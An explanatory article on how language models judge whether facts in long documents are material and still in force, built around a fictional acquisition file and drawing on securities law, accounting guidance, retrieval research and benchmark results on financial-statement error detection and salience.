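# Teaching models to judge the materiality and recency of evidence in documents

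## What it means for evidence to matter and to be current

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue and write text by training on a very large amount of it. People increasingly give such models long files, such as contracts, medical records and court papers, and ask for a report. The model has to get the facts right and pick out the ones that would change somebody's decision, a property that lawyers and accountants call materiality. It also has to work out whether each document still holds on the date of the question, because regulators amend permits, courts overrule precedents and authors withdraw papers. Research on these two judgements comes from several fields whose terms overlap in confusing ways, so this section defines them using one example.

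### A buyer's file

Suppose a buyer is considering paying $40 million for Harrow Lane Coatings, a fictional company that puts protective coatings on steel parts. The offer assumes the plant will coat 10,000 tonnes of steel a year. On 1 December 2026, the buyer's lawyers give a model the company's file and ask what could affect the purchase.

| Document | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Operating permit, 38 pages | 14 March 2022 | Allows up to 12,000 tonnes a year until March 2032, with rules on noise, waste and inspections |
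| Permit amendment, 2 pages | 9 February 2026 | Lowers the limit to 7,000 tonnes a year from 1 July 2026 and leaves the other rules alone |
| Board minutes, 9 pages | 20 May 2026 | Mostly about a new office; one sentence records a pending lawsuit in which a former customer claims $6 million for coatings that failed |
| Letters about parking, 31 pages | 2023 to 24 November 2026 | A neighbouring firm objects to staff using four of its parking spaces and wants $3,000 a year |

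Real files of this kind, which lawyers call data rooms, are bigger and messier. In *From Data Room to Report*, Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) describe a review system they are building with a German law firm. They list 72 document types, from shareholder agreements to employment contracts. The seller arranges the folders in a way that is a poor guide to legal importance, so lawyers often have to open a document just to learn what it is.

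### Relevance, salience and materiality

Relevance is how closely a passage bears on the question. Search researchers have measured it for decades, with a low threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes document collections for testing search engines. Under the working definition in NIST's *Data* (2000), a document is relevant if a person writing a report on the topic would use any part of it, however small. Assessors answer only yes or no. By that rule, every item in the Harrow Lane file, including the parking letters, is as relevant as the lawsuit to a question about the company's permits and disputes.

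*Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the complaint that topical match is not enough back to William Cooper, who in 1971 distinguished between whether a document is about the subject of a query and whether it is useful to the person asking. Usefulness depends on that person's situation, which a search engine mostly cannot observe. Engineers optimised for topical match because it is much easier to label.

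Salience is a separate concept, meaning how central a piece of information is to a document or topic. One way to observe it is to ask for shorter and shorter summaries and see which information remains. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method to study models, assuming that a well-behaved summariser with a tight word limit drops the least important information first. A ten-word summary of the parking letters would keep the quarrel over four spaces, since the letters are about nothing else. If the board minutes were cut to the same length, the new office would remain but the $6 million claim would disappear. A model could therefore summarise every document in the file faithfully, write its report from the summaries, and leave out the lawsuit.

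A fact is material to a decision if it could change what a reasonable person would decide. The lawsuit is material to the purchase because the claim equals 15% of the price. The amendment is material because the offer is based on coating 10,000 tonnes a year, and the plant is now allowed to coat only 7,000. The parking dispute is not material, because it would not change the price of a $40 million company. But a buyer who wanted the land and planned to close the plant could ignore the tonnage limit and might care a lot about who owns the parking spaces. The materiality threshold is how large an effect must be to count, and securities law and accounting have formal standards for it.

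A natural way to make this precise is to take something away and see what changes. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) does so for passages and answers. The utility *u* of a passage *d*, for a given model and question, is

*u(d) = accuracy of the model's answer with d − accuracy of its answer with no passage at all.*

The analogous test for materiality would compare the decision a reasonable buyer makes knowing the fact with the decision the same buyer makes without it. The test has to remove every copy of the fact, not just one passage that states it. Suppose a cover letter in the file repeats the new 7,000-tonne limit. Deleting only the amendment or only the letter wouldn't change the decision, because the buyer could still read the limit in the other document, yet the limit is as material as it was without the letter. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a paper on models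 that search in several steps, describes such a passage as "real evidence and causally inert at the same time".

The utility formula also depends on what the model can answer without the passage. A passage scores zero if the model would have answered correctly anyway, even if the whole purchase depends on the information in it.

How much a fact matters also depends on other facts. An insurance policy that covers faulty coatings seems unimportant on its own, but may be worth $6 million when read alongside the lawsuit. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about search, where most methods score each document on its own even though its usefulness often depends on which other documents are present.

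### Recency and temporal applicability

Recency is how long ago a document was written or published. Temporal applicability is whether what the document says still holds on the date the question is about. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, point out that the same text can be a proper basis for an answer at one date and stale at another. They assign a piece of evidence a validity interval, which runs from the date it takes effect to the date it stops applying. The evidence applies at time *t* if *t* falls inside the interval.

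At Harrow Lane, the 12,000-tonne limit applies from 14 March 2022 to 30 June 2026, and the 7,000-tonne limit applies from 1 July 2026. The right answer on 1 December is therefore 7,000. Somebody who asked for the current limit in April 2026 should have been told 12,000, even though the amendment was already two months old. For this reason, *TimelyRAG* (2026), which presents a search method for documents that exist in several versions, records the date a version became available separately from the period a clause covers. It gives priority to the period covered wherever that is known. If the question's date falls outside that period, the document's score drops gradually with the distance from the nearest boundary. This is reasonable for ordering search results but doesn't suit a permit, where a limit that ended yesterday is as void as one that ended ten years ago.

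The period a document covers can also differ from its publication date. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of question answering that involves time, gives the example of a 2013 news article about the 2010 Academy Awards. According to the survey, systems still often use the publication date as a stand-in for freshness, presumably because it is the date most likely to be on the page.

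A document's age is an unreliable guide to whether it is current. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one of its models on unsolved mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them for errors less than 24 hours later. By contrast, a tenant in England who strips the woods on rented land without written permission can still breach the *Statute of Marlborough 1267 [Waste]*. Parliament repealed some of its words in 1881 and left the rest in force.

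The amendment in the invented file is similar to that partial repeal. It replaces one number in a 38-page permit, and the rules on noise, waste and inspections still bind the plant until 2032. A model that treated the whole 2022 permit as superseded would get the tonnage right but lose everything else. Validity intervals apply to individual statements, and statements in the same document can have different intervals.

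Some questions are about the past, so always preferring the newest statement is also wrong. If an inspector alleges that the plant exceeded its limit in 2025, the relevant figure is 12,000. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) makes this point about medical negligence. A court may have to judge a doctor by the medical knowledge valid at the time of the treatment, and relying only on the newest sources would mean judging the doctor by knowledge that nobody had then.

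A superseded statement can still be material to a decision about the future. Harrow Lane earned its 2025 profits under the old limit, and a buyer who does not know that will be too optimistic about future profits.

### Where a model's information comes from

A language model gets information in two ways, the first of which is training. The developer runs a large amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. As a by-product, the weights retain traces of facts, but not dated documents that the model can consult, so a fact learned this way usually comes without a reliable record of its source or date.

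A model's training data ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and the model knows little or nothing about what happened afterwards. OpenAI's documentation for *GPT-6 Astra* gives the cutoff as 30 April 2026. Developers sometimes give two dates for one model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, but the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives February 2025 as the date through which Haiku 4.5's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data covers its final months thinly.

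Information that predates a model's cutoff may also be missing from its training data. The Harrow Lane amendment is a two-page notice to a mid-sized company, dated February 2026, and may never have been in any training data. If a trade magazine wrote about the generous new permit in 2022, the training data might well contain the old limit but nothing more recent.

The second route is the input, which is the text that the user or a surrounding program gives the model along with the question. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists an input limit of a million tokens (pieces of words) for Claude Fable 5.2. That is roughly half a million words, so the Harrow Lane file would fit many times over. Some collections are too large to fit, and long inputs cost money, so many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they search first and give the model only what the search finds.

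In a common version, a program cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A reranker, which may be another model or a simple rule, then reorders these passages, and the top few go into the model's input. With an ordinary search engine, the buyer could scroll down and spot the amendment in sixth place. In RAG, the model reads the results instead, and if the system passes on only the top five, the buyer gets a fluent answer with no sign that anything is missing.

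Similarity of meaning carries almost no information about time. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose deadline changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the deadline matches both versions nearly equally, so the search cannot tell them apart. The same would happen with Harrow Lane's two tonnage limits. Sorting the results by date would put a letter about parking first, because it is the newest item in the file. *When Old Facts Return* (2026), which includes a similar sort among the methods it compares, warns that sorting this way can sacrifice relevance.

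### Why finding is easier than weighing

Harrow Lane's file is small enough to give the model in full, without a search. The model then has both limits in front of it and only has to judge them. The needle-in-a-haystack test, a popular way to test models on long inputs, doesn't test this judgement. The tester hides a short sentence in a long text and asks the model for it, varying the length of the text and how deep the sentence is hidden. The version in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) hides a recommendation to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside an essay by the programmer Paul Graham. Other versions hide a pass key, which *LiveLongBench* (2025) describes as testing retrieval rather than inference.

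Several things make such a task comparatively easy. The question describes what to look for, and *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes the needle as recognisable by its "clear irrelevance" to the text around it. Once the model has found the sentence, it can ignore everything else, and the tester can check the answer by comparing two strings. Finding the sentence is harder when the question and the passage use different words, or when the text contains decoys, but the answer is still stated somewhere in the text.

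No single place in the file shows how much a fact matters. Nothing in the amendment marks it as important to this buyer, and it reads like any other two-page notice from a regulator. To see that it matters, the model has to connect the 7,000 tonnes with the 10,000 tonnes the offer is based on, know roughly how a coating plant makes money, and notice that no other document restores the old limit, which requires reading the whole file. The result is also harder to check, because two competent lawyers could rank the lawsuit and the amendment differently without either being wrong.

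The system that Hübers and colleagues are building divides the work at about this line. The model answers set questions about each document and supplies the supporting passage with its page number. Lawyers then add the risk ratings, which the model that drafts the report may not change. Matching amendments to the agreements they alter is planned but not yet built. If such a system processed the Harrow Lane file one document at a time, it would correctly copy 12,000 tonnes from the permit and 7,000 from the amendment, and a lawyer would have to notice that only one of these figures still applies.

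## Setting a materiality threshold and testing models against it

A model that reports on the Harrow Lane file and anyone who checks its report need the same rule for which facts to include. American securities law has one. A company may be liable if it misstates or omits a material fact when it asks shareholders to vote or makes public statements its investors rely on, so the courts have had to define "material". Accountants use essentially the same definition. They also have a rule of thumb that errors under 5% don't matter, which regulators accept only as a starting point.

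### The legal standard

The leading case is *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which FindLaw reproduces. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and five of TSC's ten directors were its nominees. The two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of all TSC's assets to National for National's shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later). A shareholder sued over facts missing from the document the companies sent to voters. The appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court found this standard too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Justice Marshall wrote that under a low standard, managers who fear lawsuits may "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

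The shareholder only has to prove that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, not that it would have changed the vote. The importance of a fact therefore depends on what the reader already knows. The companies had not mentioned that National's president chaired TSC's board, but voters knew that National owned 34% of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10%, and that half the directors were National's nominees. Given this, the Court would not call the missing detail obviously important.

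Another omission in the case looks much worse at first, but the Court refused to declare it material without a trial. The companies told shareholders that a bank considered the deal fair, partly because it paid a substantial premium over the market price of their shares. They left out that the bank valued National's warrants at about $3.50 each, while the market price was $5.25. Using the bank's value reduced the premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%. But TSC's share price had risen since early October, when the companies set the terms, and they argued that news of the deal had caused the rise. Over the October price, the premium was 14% even at the bank's value for the warrants.

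Some facts concern events that may never happen, such as the merger in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Basic v Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its officers had been discussing one with Combustion Engineering since 1976. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the merger became public sued the company. Basic argued that talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected this and required courts to consider both the probability that the event will occur and its magnitude for the company. Board resolutions and instructions to investment banks can be evidence of probability, and the size of the two companies can be evidence of magnitude. Justice Blackmun accepted in the opinion that a fixed line is easier to follow, but reasoned that any test that makes one fact always decisive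 will include too much or too little.

This makes the former customer's $6 million claim against Harrow Lane harder to assess. If the customer has a one in ten chance of winning in full, the expected cost is $600,000, or 1.5% of the purchase price. At even odds it is $3 million. The board minutes don't include the odds, so a model should look for the company's legal advice as well as report the $6 million. The expected cost can also understate how serious a claim is when losing it would bankrupt the buyer, even if the chance of losing is small.

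### The 5% rule of thumb

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) gives the views of the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, on errors in company accounts. It opens with a company whose errors add up to a 4% overstatement of net income. No single item is wrong by more than 5%, so the managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. The staff's answer is that they may not assume this. A 5% threshold is acceptable as an initial step, but relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". An error below 5% may well be material if it

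- masks a change in earnings or another trend
- hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts
- turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse
- concerns a part of the business that plays a significant role in its profits
- affects compliance with regulations, loan terms or other contracts
- increases the managers' pay
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

The staff also ask whether the wrong number was an estimate or something the company could have measured precisely. They say the list is incomplete.

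Suppose Harrow Lane reports an annual profit of $4.1 million, the true figure is $3.95 million, and its bank may demand repayment of a loan if profit falls below $4 million. The error is under 4%, but it hides a breach of the loan terms that could close the company. The same $150,000 error at a company with no debt probably wouldn't matter. A model given only the accounts can't distinguish these cases, because the loan agreement is a separate document.

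According to the bulletin, companies and auditors should consider each error separately and then all of them together. Small errors that recur for several years can add up to a material one. A material error is also still material when another error offsets it. If a company materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading.

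A footnote in the Federal Register (1999) version of the bulletin says that it isn't definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts, so applying it to a buyer's file is an analogy. It has lasted within accounting, where experts advising an SEC committee saw no need to revise it after 25 years, according to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024). Adding up errors also remains a current issue for auditors. *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors’ treatment of misstatements* (Jha, 2026) reported in December that staff at the US audit regulator had issued guidance on applying the existing standards when auditors accumulate the misstatements found.

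Auditors set numerical thresholds, but seemingly not by formula. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, which uses the amounts that auditors reported to that regulator, finds that the thresholds vary with income, revenue and assets, weighted differently for each client, rather than simply following a rule such as 5% of pretax income. A model that has learned "5% of profit" from textbooks has therefore learned a cruder method than the one auditors use.

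### Materiality as a change of decision

Decision theory offers a more exact definition, which starts from the reader's choice:

*value of information = expected payoff of choosing after seeing it − expected payoff of choosing without it.*

The first term is an average over everything the document might contain, weighted by how likely each possibility is. If the reader would make the same choice whatever the document contained, the document's value is zero.

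Suppose that buying Harrow Lane leaves the buyer $10 million better off with probability *p* and $15 million worse off otherwise. In millions of dollars, the expected payoff is

*10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15,*

which is positive when *p* is above 0.6. The buyer begins with *p* = 0.70, expects to gain $2.5 million, and intends to go ahead. Then a document brings bad news that lowers *p* to 0.65. The buyer still goes ahead, so on a strict reading this document is immaterial.

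Suppose a second document contains independent bad news of the same strength. Independent evidence multiplies the odds, so we first convert the probabilities to odds. A probability of 0.70 means odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and a probability of 0.65 means odds of 1.86. The first document therefore multiplied the odds by about 0.796. The second document does the same, which lowers the odds to 1.48. This is a probability of about 0.596, just below the threshold, so the buyer should no longer go ahead with the purchase. If the buyer had read only the second document, *p* would have been 0.65 and the purchase would have gone ahead.

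Calculating the value of information before anybody opens the documents gives the same result. Suppose each document contains bad news in 39% of the cases where the purchase would succeed and in 49% of the cases where it would fail, which gives the strength above. If the buyer reads only one, *p* falls to 0.65 after bad news or rises to about 0.74 otherwise. The buyer purchases either way, so each document alone is worth nothing. If the buyer reads both, there is an 18% chance that both are bad, and walking away then avoids an expected loss of about $88,000, so the pair is worth roughly $16,000.

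This is why a system has to judge materiality in aggregate. If it scores each document separately and discards whatever wouldn't change the decision, it will discard both documents and recommend a bad purchase, with no sign of a problem in its notes. Checking every combination of facts isn't practical, since 100 facts already make 4,950 pairs. But independent pieces of evidence add up on a log-odds scale, so a system can keep a running total. Moving from 0.70 to 0.60 takes 0.44 on that scale, and each of the two documents contributes 0.23, so together they are enough. In practice, the system needs a low threshold for keeping a fact under consideration and a higher one for featuring it in the report. Search evaluators make a similar, coarser distinction when they label the small units of information in an answer as "vital" or "okay".

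The total must count each fact only once, so if the second document only repeats the first, *p* stays at 0.65. The total must also include good news. Even if an insurance policy offsets the lawsuit, a report should still mention both, because the buyer will want to check that the policy covers the claim.

The strict reading excludes the first document, even though it halved the buyer's expected gain from $2.5 million to $1.25 million and most buyers would be angry to learn of it afterwards. It would probably be material under the standard in *TSC*, because a reasonable buyer would give it weight even if it didn't change the decision. The two tests disagree here because the example allowed only two choices. A buyer who could renegotiate would use the document to ask for $1.25 million off the price, so it would meet the strict test too. Anyone who asks a model for the material facts should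 therefore tell it which options are open.

### Testing models on altered accounts

Financial statements are convenient for testing models because a researcher can insert an error of known size. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) alters one number at a time in the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 S&P 500 companies. Some changes stop a column from adding up. Others make net income differ between two statements, or make last year's closing balance disagree with this year's opening one. The changes range from 0.5% to 20% of the original number.

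Panda gave models 105 sets of statements, 43 without errors and 62 with one error each, and asked whether each set was consistent. The prompt listed the checks to perform step by step and included an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. Fourteen of the fifteen models completed the test. The results for the other model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were unusable because too many requests to it failed.

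| Model | Faulty statements flagged | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
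| Simple program with 15 fixed checks | 51.6% | 0% |

The middle column is recall, the share of real errors that a system catches. The last column is the false positive rate. Nine of the fourteen models flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean statements. Seven of those nine flagged every statement, so their perfect recall isn't evidence that they can tell errors from clean statements.

The models mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 of them pointed to real gaps between the numbers shown. The gaps arose because Panda had built the statements from machine-readable tags in the companies' filings, which yield only some of the line items. For example, Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory add up to $18.2 billion, but its total current assets are $35.0 billion. The difference consists of items such as prepaid expenses,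 which were missing from the statement, and GPT-4.1 called it an error. On one of the two clean statements it passed, Berkshire Hathaway's, GPT-4.1 wrote that the numbers agreed "within the level of detail given", a qualification missing from all 41 false alarms.

The prompt is partly responsible for the false alarms. One of its steps asks whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets, which they don't for an ordinary large company. Panda also wrote a version that warns models about omitted lines but reports no results for it, so we don't know how much the warning would reduce false alarms. MiniMax M2.5 flagged everything even without the checklist, which suggests that the wording isn't the whole explanation, at least for that model. With 15 checks that must hold exactly, the simple program raised no false alarms but missed about half the errors. When Panda extended it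 to 30 checks, including some that hold only if every line is visible, it caught all the errors but also flagged every clean statement.

An earlier experiment fits this explanation. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 the transactions behind each statement, so the models had a complete record to check it against. Neither model flagged a clean statement, and both noticed every statement with a single error. GPT-4 had written the transactions and inserted the errors, which may have made the errors easy to spot. GPT-4 found the wrong entry 74% of the time, but it completed the whole audit, including citing the accounting standard and correcting the table, in only 4% of cases.

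Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score in Panda's test is partly due to formatting. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise reports whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered numbers, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell to 79%, still with no false alarms. Qwen 3's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed the same. Panda has no rounded results for the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 also did much better than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which is odd, and Panda does not determine why. Panda recommends testing again whenever the model or its settings change. That applies to every model released since these runs in March and May 2026.

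This test measures numerical consistency, which is quite different from materiality. It counts a 0.5% error as much as a 20% error, so a model that deliberately ignored small errors would lose marks. The percentages are also relative to the altered line, not to the company's profit. At a retailer with a 3% profit margin, a 0.5% error in revenue could equal a sixth of the year's profit, while a 20% error in a minor line might be negligible. The input also contains no loan agreement, analysts' forecast or bonus plan, so the model can't apply any of the SEC's qualitative factors. The test does measure whether a model can read an untidy but correct document without flagging errors, which it must be able to do to apply any materiality threshold.

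### What false alarms do to a reviewer

In Panda's sample, 59% of the statements contained an error. Real collections contain far fewer, which changes how useful the same model is. What matters to a reviewer is precision, the share of flagged items that are really faulty:

*precision = faulty items flagged ÷ all items flagged.*

Suppose a firm has 1,000 statements, of which 50 are faulty, and uses a model with full recall and a 95% false positive rate. The model flags all 50 faulty statements and about 902 of the 950 clean ones, so its precision is 50 out of 952, or about 5%. The reviewer already knew that 5% of the statements were faulty, so the flags add almost nothing beyond letting the reviewer skip about 48 clean statements. GPT-4.1 has about these error rates, but its precision in the test was 60%, almost entirely because of the number of errors Panda put in the sample.

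At the other end of the table, no false alarms in 43 clean statements is weaker evidence of a low false positive rate than it looks. A model with a true false positive rate of *f* has a (1 − *f*)^43 chance of raising no false alarms in 43 independent tries, which is still 5% when *f* is 6.7%. The common shortcut of dividing three by the number of tries gives 7%, and Panda's method gives an upper limit of 8.2%. At a rate of 7%, the firm with 1,000 statements would get 66 or 67 false alarms. With the 79% recall that Claude Sonnet 4 had on rounded numbers, the model would also flag about 40 faulty statements, so its precision would be around 37%. The test result is therefore compatible with any precision from 37% to 100%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 clean statements with no false alarms.

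Material facts are probably rarer in a buyer's file than errors are in this example. If a file contains 2,000 facts and five are material, a model that finds all five but also reports 5% of the immaterial facts gives the buyer a list of about 105 items. This is the avalanche that Justice Marshall worried about.

Whether such a list is acceptable depends on the costs. A fact is worth flagging when the probability that it is material, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of checking it. If a lawyer can check an item for $200 and a missed fact costs the buyer $100,000, anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being material is worth flagging. Checking all 105 items would cost $21,000, so on these numbers the long list is well worth checking. But this assumes that the lawyer reads the hundredth item as carefully as the first, which is unlikely, so a model that can't shorten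 the list should at least put the items most likely to be material at the top.

### Misleading by omission

Some accounts are internally consistent but still misleading. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from SEC enforcement releases that describe what 84 companies did wrong. In one task, a model reads a passage of management commentary from a company's filing and decides whether it is misleading. The benchmark labels all 294 passages misleading, but GPT-5.5 classified only 4.1% of them that way. The best of eight models, a version of Qwen3 32B that reasons before it answers, reached 24.5%.

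GPT-5.5 is also one of the models that flagged every clean statement in Panda's test, which gave it a list of sums to check. In the other experiment, where it read smooth prose, it objected to almost nothing. The two experiments ran the model in different ways, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that it has no stable threshold for flagging a problem.

The benchmark's design partly explains the low scores. One passage, from the newspaper publisher Tribune, says revenue rose 2%, or $131 million. According to the enforcement record, two of its newspapers had inflated their circulation figures, but the passage doesn't mention this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered that the passage was not misleading. Liu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to checking whether a text's statements are false without asking what it leaves out. That is a real weakness, and the lawsuit buried in Harrow Lane's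 board minutes shows why it matters. But the model received only the passage, and a careful accountant with nothing else to go on might have given the same answer. The set also contains no honest passages, so it can't be used to measure a false positive rate, and a program that always answered "misleading" would score 100%.

The same problem affects another task, in which models receive the original and corrected figures and judge whether management's explanation of the change is right. The explanation is wrong in all 34 cases, and the models scored between 97% and 100%. Their written reasons are more informative than their scores. MQ Associates had reported a profit of $1.2 million for 2002 and later corrected it to a loss of $3.7 million. The error had made a loss look like a profit, which is one of the items on the SEC's list. GPT-5.5 rejected the explanation because it discussed growth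 between 1997 and 2000. That is a good reason, but the model didn't find the actual cause, which was that the company had set aside too little for bills it would not collect in full.

A third task asks for the type of misconduct, given a description of it. GPT-5.5 did best, with 52% correct across five types, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common type. It misclassified Tribune's case because the description contains the words "fictitious sales", which also appear in the definition of revenue fraud, although the fictitious sales concerned newspaper circulation. The labels in all three tasks depend on what regulators later established, and developers can also use such outcomes for training.

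A direct test of qualitative materiality would keep the size of an error fixed and change its context, for instance by adding the loan agreement to Harrow Lane's accounts. None of these three benchmarks does this. Pierpoint (September 2025) wrote in *Testing Gen AI platforms*, a piece for a British accountants' institute, that the case for calculating materiality with chatbots "has not been made".

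*ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models and human investors rank six drivers of long-term company value, where 1 is the most important. Both put strategy first and operational performance second. They differ most over capital structure, meaning how a company finances itself with debt and shares. Investors gave it an average rank of 4.13, about level with corporate culture, while the models' average was 5.84, close to last. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o put it last in essentially all of 100 responses, and Claude Sonnet 4 put it fifth. Loan terms are part of capital structure, so a model with this ranking might give too little weight to the breach hidden by Harrow Lane's $150,000 error. But the rankings are for companies in aggregate, and a model that ranks capital structure low in general could still recognise the danger when it reads the loan agreement.

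## Measuring what a model already treats as important

Those rankings of value drivers came from asking the models directly. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* compares what models rate as important with what they keep as their summaries get shorter, and compares both with experts' ratings. The study is from 2025 and the newest models it tested are GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but other researchers have since tested related questions on models from 2026.

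### How the probe works

The method needs a set of similar documents, such as abstracts of clinical trials.

1. A model summarises each document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length.
2. GPT-4o reads summaries of different lengths and writes questions that most documents of this kind would answer. A program groups questions that ask the same thing, and the researchers merge the remaining duplicates by hand.
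3. Llama 3.1 8B answers each question from the full document and splits its answer into short separate claims.
4. A small checking model decides which of these claims each summary supports.

The answerability *f* of a question *t* from a summary *s* is then

*f(t, s) = claims in the answer to t that s supports ÷ all claims in the answer to t.*

The researchers average this over all documents that answer the question. If the average is still high for 10-word summaries, the model treats that content as highly salient.

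Suppose a model summarises Harrow Lane's board minutes, and two of the questions are about the new office and about legal claims. The full answer about the office has three claims: the board approved it, staff move in October, and the rent is $90,000 a year. The answer about the lawsuit also has three: a former customer is suing, the coatings failed, and the customer wants $6 million. The scores might look like this:

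| Word limit | New office | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 |

The model treats the office as more salient than the lawsuit. The 100-word summary mentions the lawsuit and the failed coatings but omits the $6 million. The formula counts every claim equally, so a score of 0.67 doesn't show that the missing claim is the one the buyer needs most.

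In practice, GPT-4o might never have written the question about legal claims, because it has to write questions that most documents of a given type can answer, and most board minutes don't record a lawsuit. The probe shows how a model treats what a genre usually contains, but it is poor at finding unusual facts, and many material facts are unusual. To test a model on buyers' files, somebody would have to write the questions beforehand, based on what buyers need to know.

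Comparisons between models also require summaries of similar length. The models in the study generally wrote less than the limit, and the older ones were less consistent. Some newer models still fall well short of the limits they are given. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models to answer debate questions in up to 200 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 190 words on average and Grok 4 only 107. Grok 4 may leave out an argument that Claude includes because it wrote little more than half as much.

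### What the models kept

The 2025 study covers 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, and four kinds of text: 200 clinical trial abstracts, the related-work sections of 185 papers on language processing, the discussion sections of 106 astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts averaging almost 11,000 words each. The researchers chose unusual summarising tasks so that the models would have seen few ready-made examples in training.

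For clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries tended to include the focus of the study and the patients' condition. The study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts mention adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them consistently, so the models weren't just keeping whatever abstracts usually contain.

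Each model ranked the questions in almost the same order every time. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.98, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. A baseline that produced random summaries of the right length scored 0.92, so the models' result is less impressive than it sounds. The baseline scored this high because averaging over a hundred or so documents removes most of the random variation, and a question whose answer takes up a lot of the text will probably score high whatever the summariser selects.

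A stricter comparison checks whether two runs include the same individual claims. The models agreed with themselves at about 0.80 on clinical trials and 0.75 on the other texts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So a model's priorities are stable across a collection, but two summaries of the same document still differ in some details.

The newer models in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's experiment also had a small stable core of arguments. An argument was core for a model if the model asserted it in at least half of its five answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words. Only 13% to 22% of the 243 arguments, which covered 28 contested topics, qualified, and models whose answers varied more between runs had fewer core arguments. All eight models also gave more space to libertarian arguments than to authoritarian ones, and more to left-wing than to right-wing arguments,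 so asking a second model to check the first one's emphasis would not have revealed the slant.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, used a simpler measure and found that models share priorities. They had seven models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families write ten summaries of each text, then counted how many of the ten contained each word. The models resembled one another more than they resembled older summarising programs, and models from the same family were especially similar. The 2025 study found no consistent family resemblance, perhaps because it compared claims rather than words.

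### How far experts agree

Eighteen experts rated the importance of the questions from 1 to 5. Three physicians rated the questions for clinical trials, and five graduate students or faculty members rated those for each of the other kinds of text. The ranking derived from a model's summaries correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.24 on average, compared with 0.22 for the random baseline.

The results behind these averages differ widely between kinds of text, and the experts also disagreed with each other. The table gives the rank correlations, with GPT-4o-mini as the example because it has results for all four kinds of text.

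| Text | Two experts | Estimated ceiling | GPT-4o-mini's ratings and experts | GPT-4o-mini's summaries and experts | Random summaries and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
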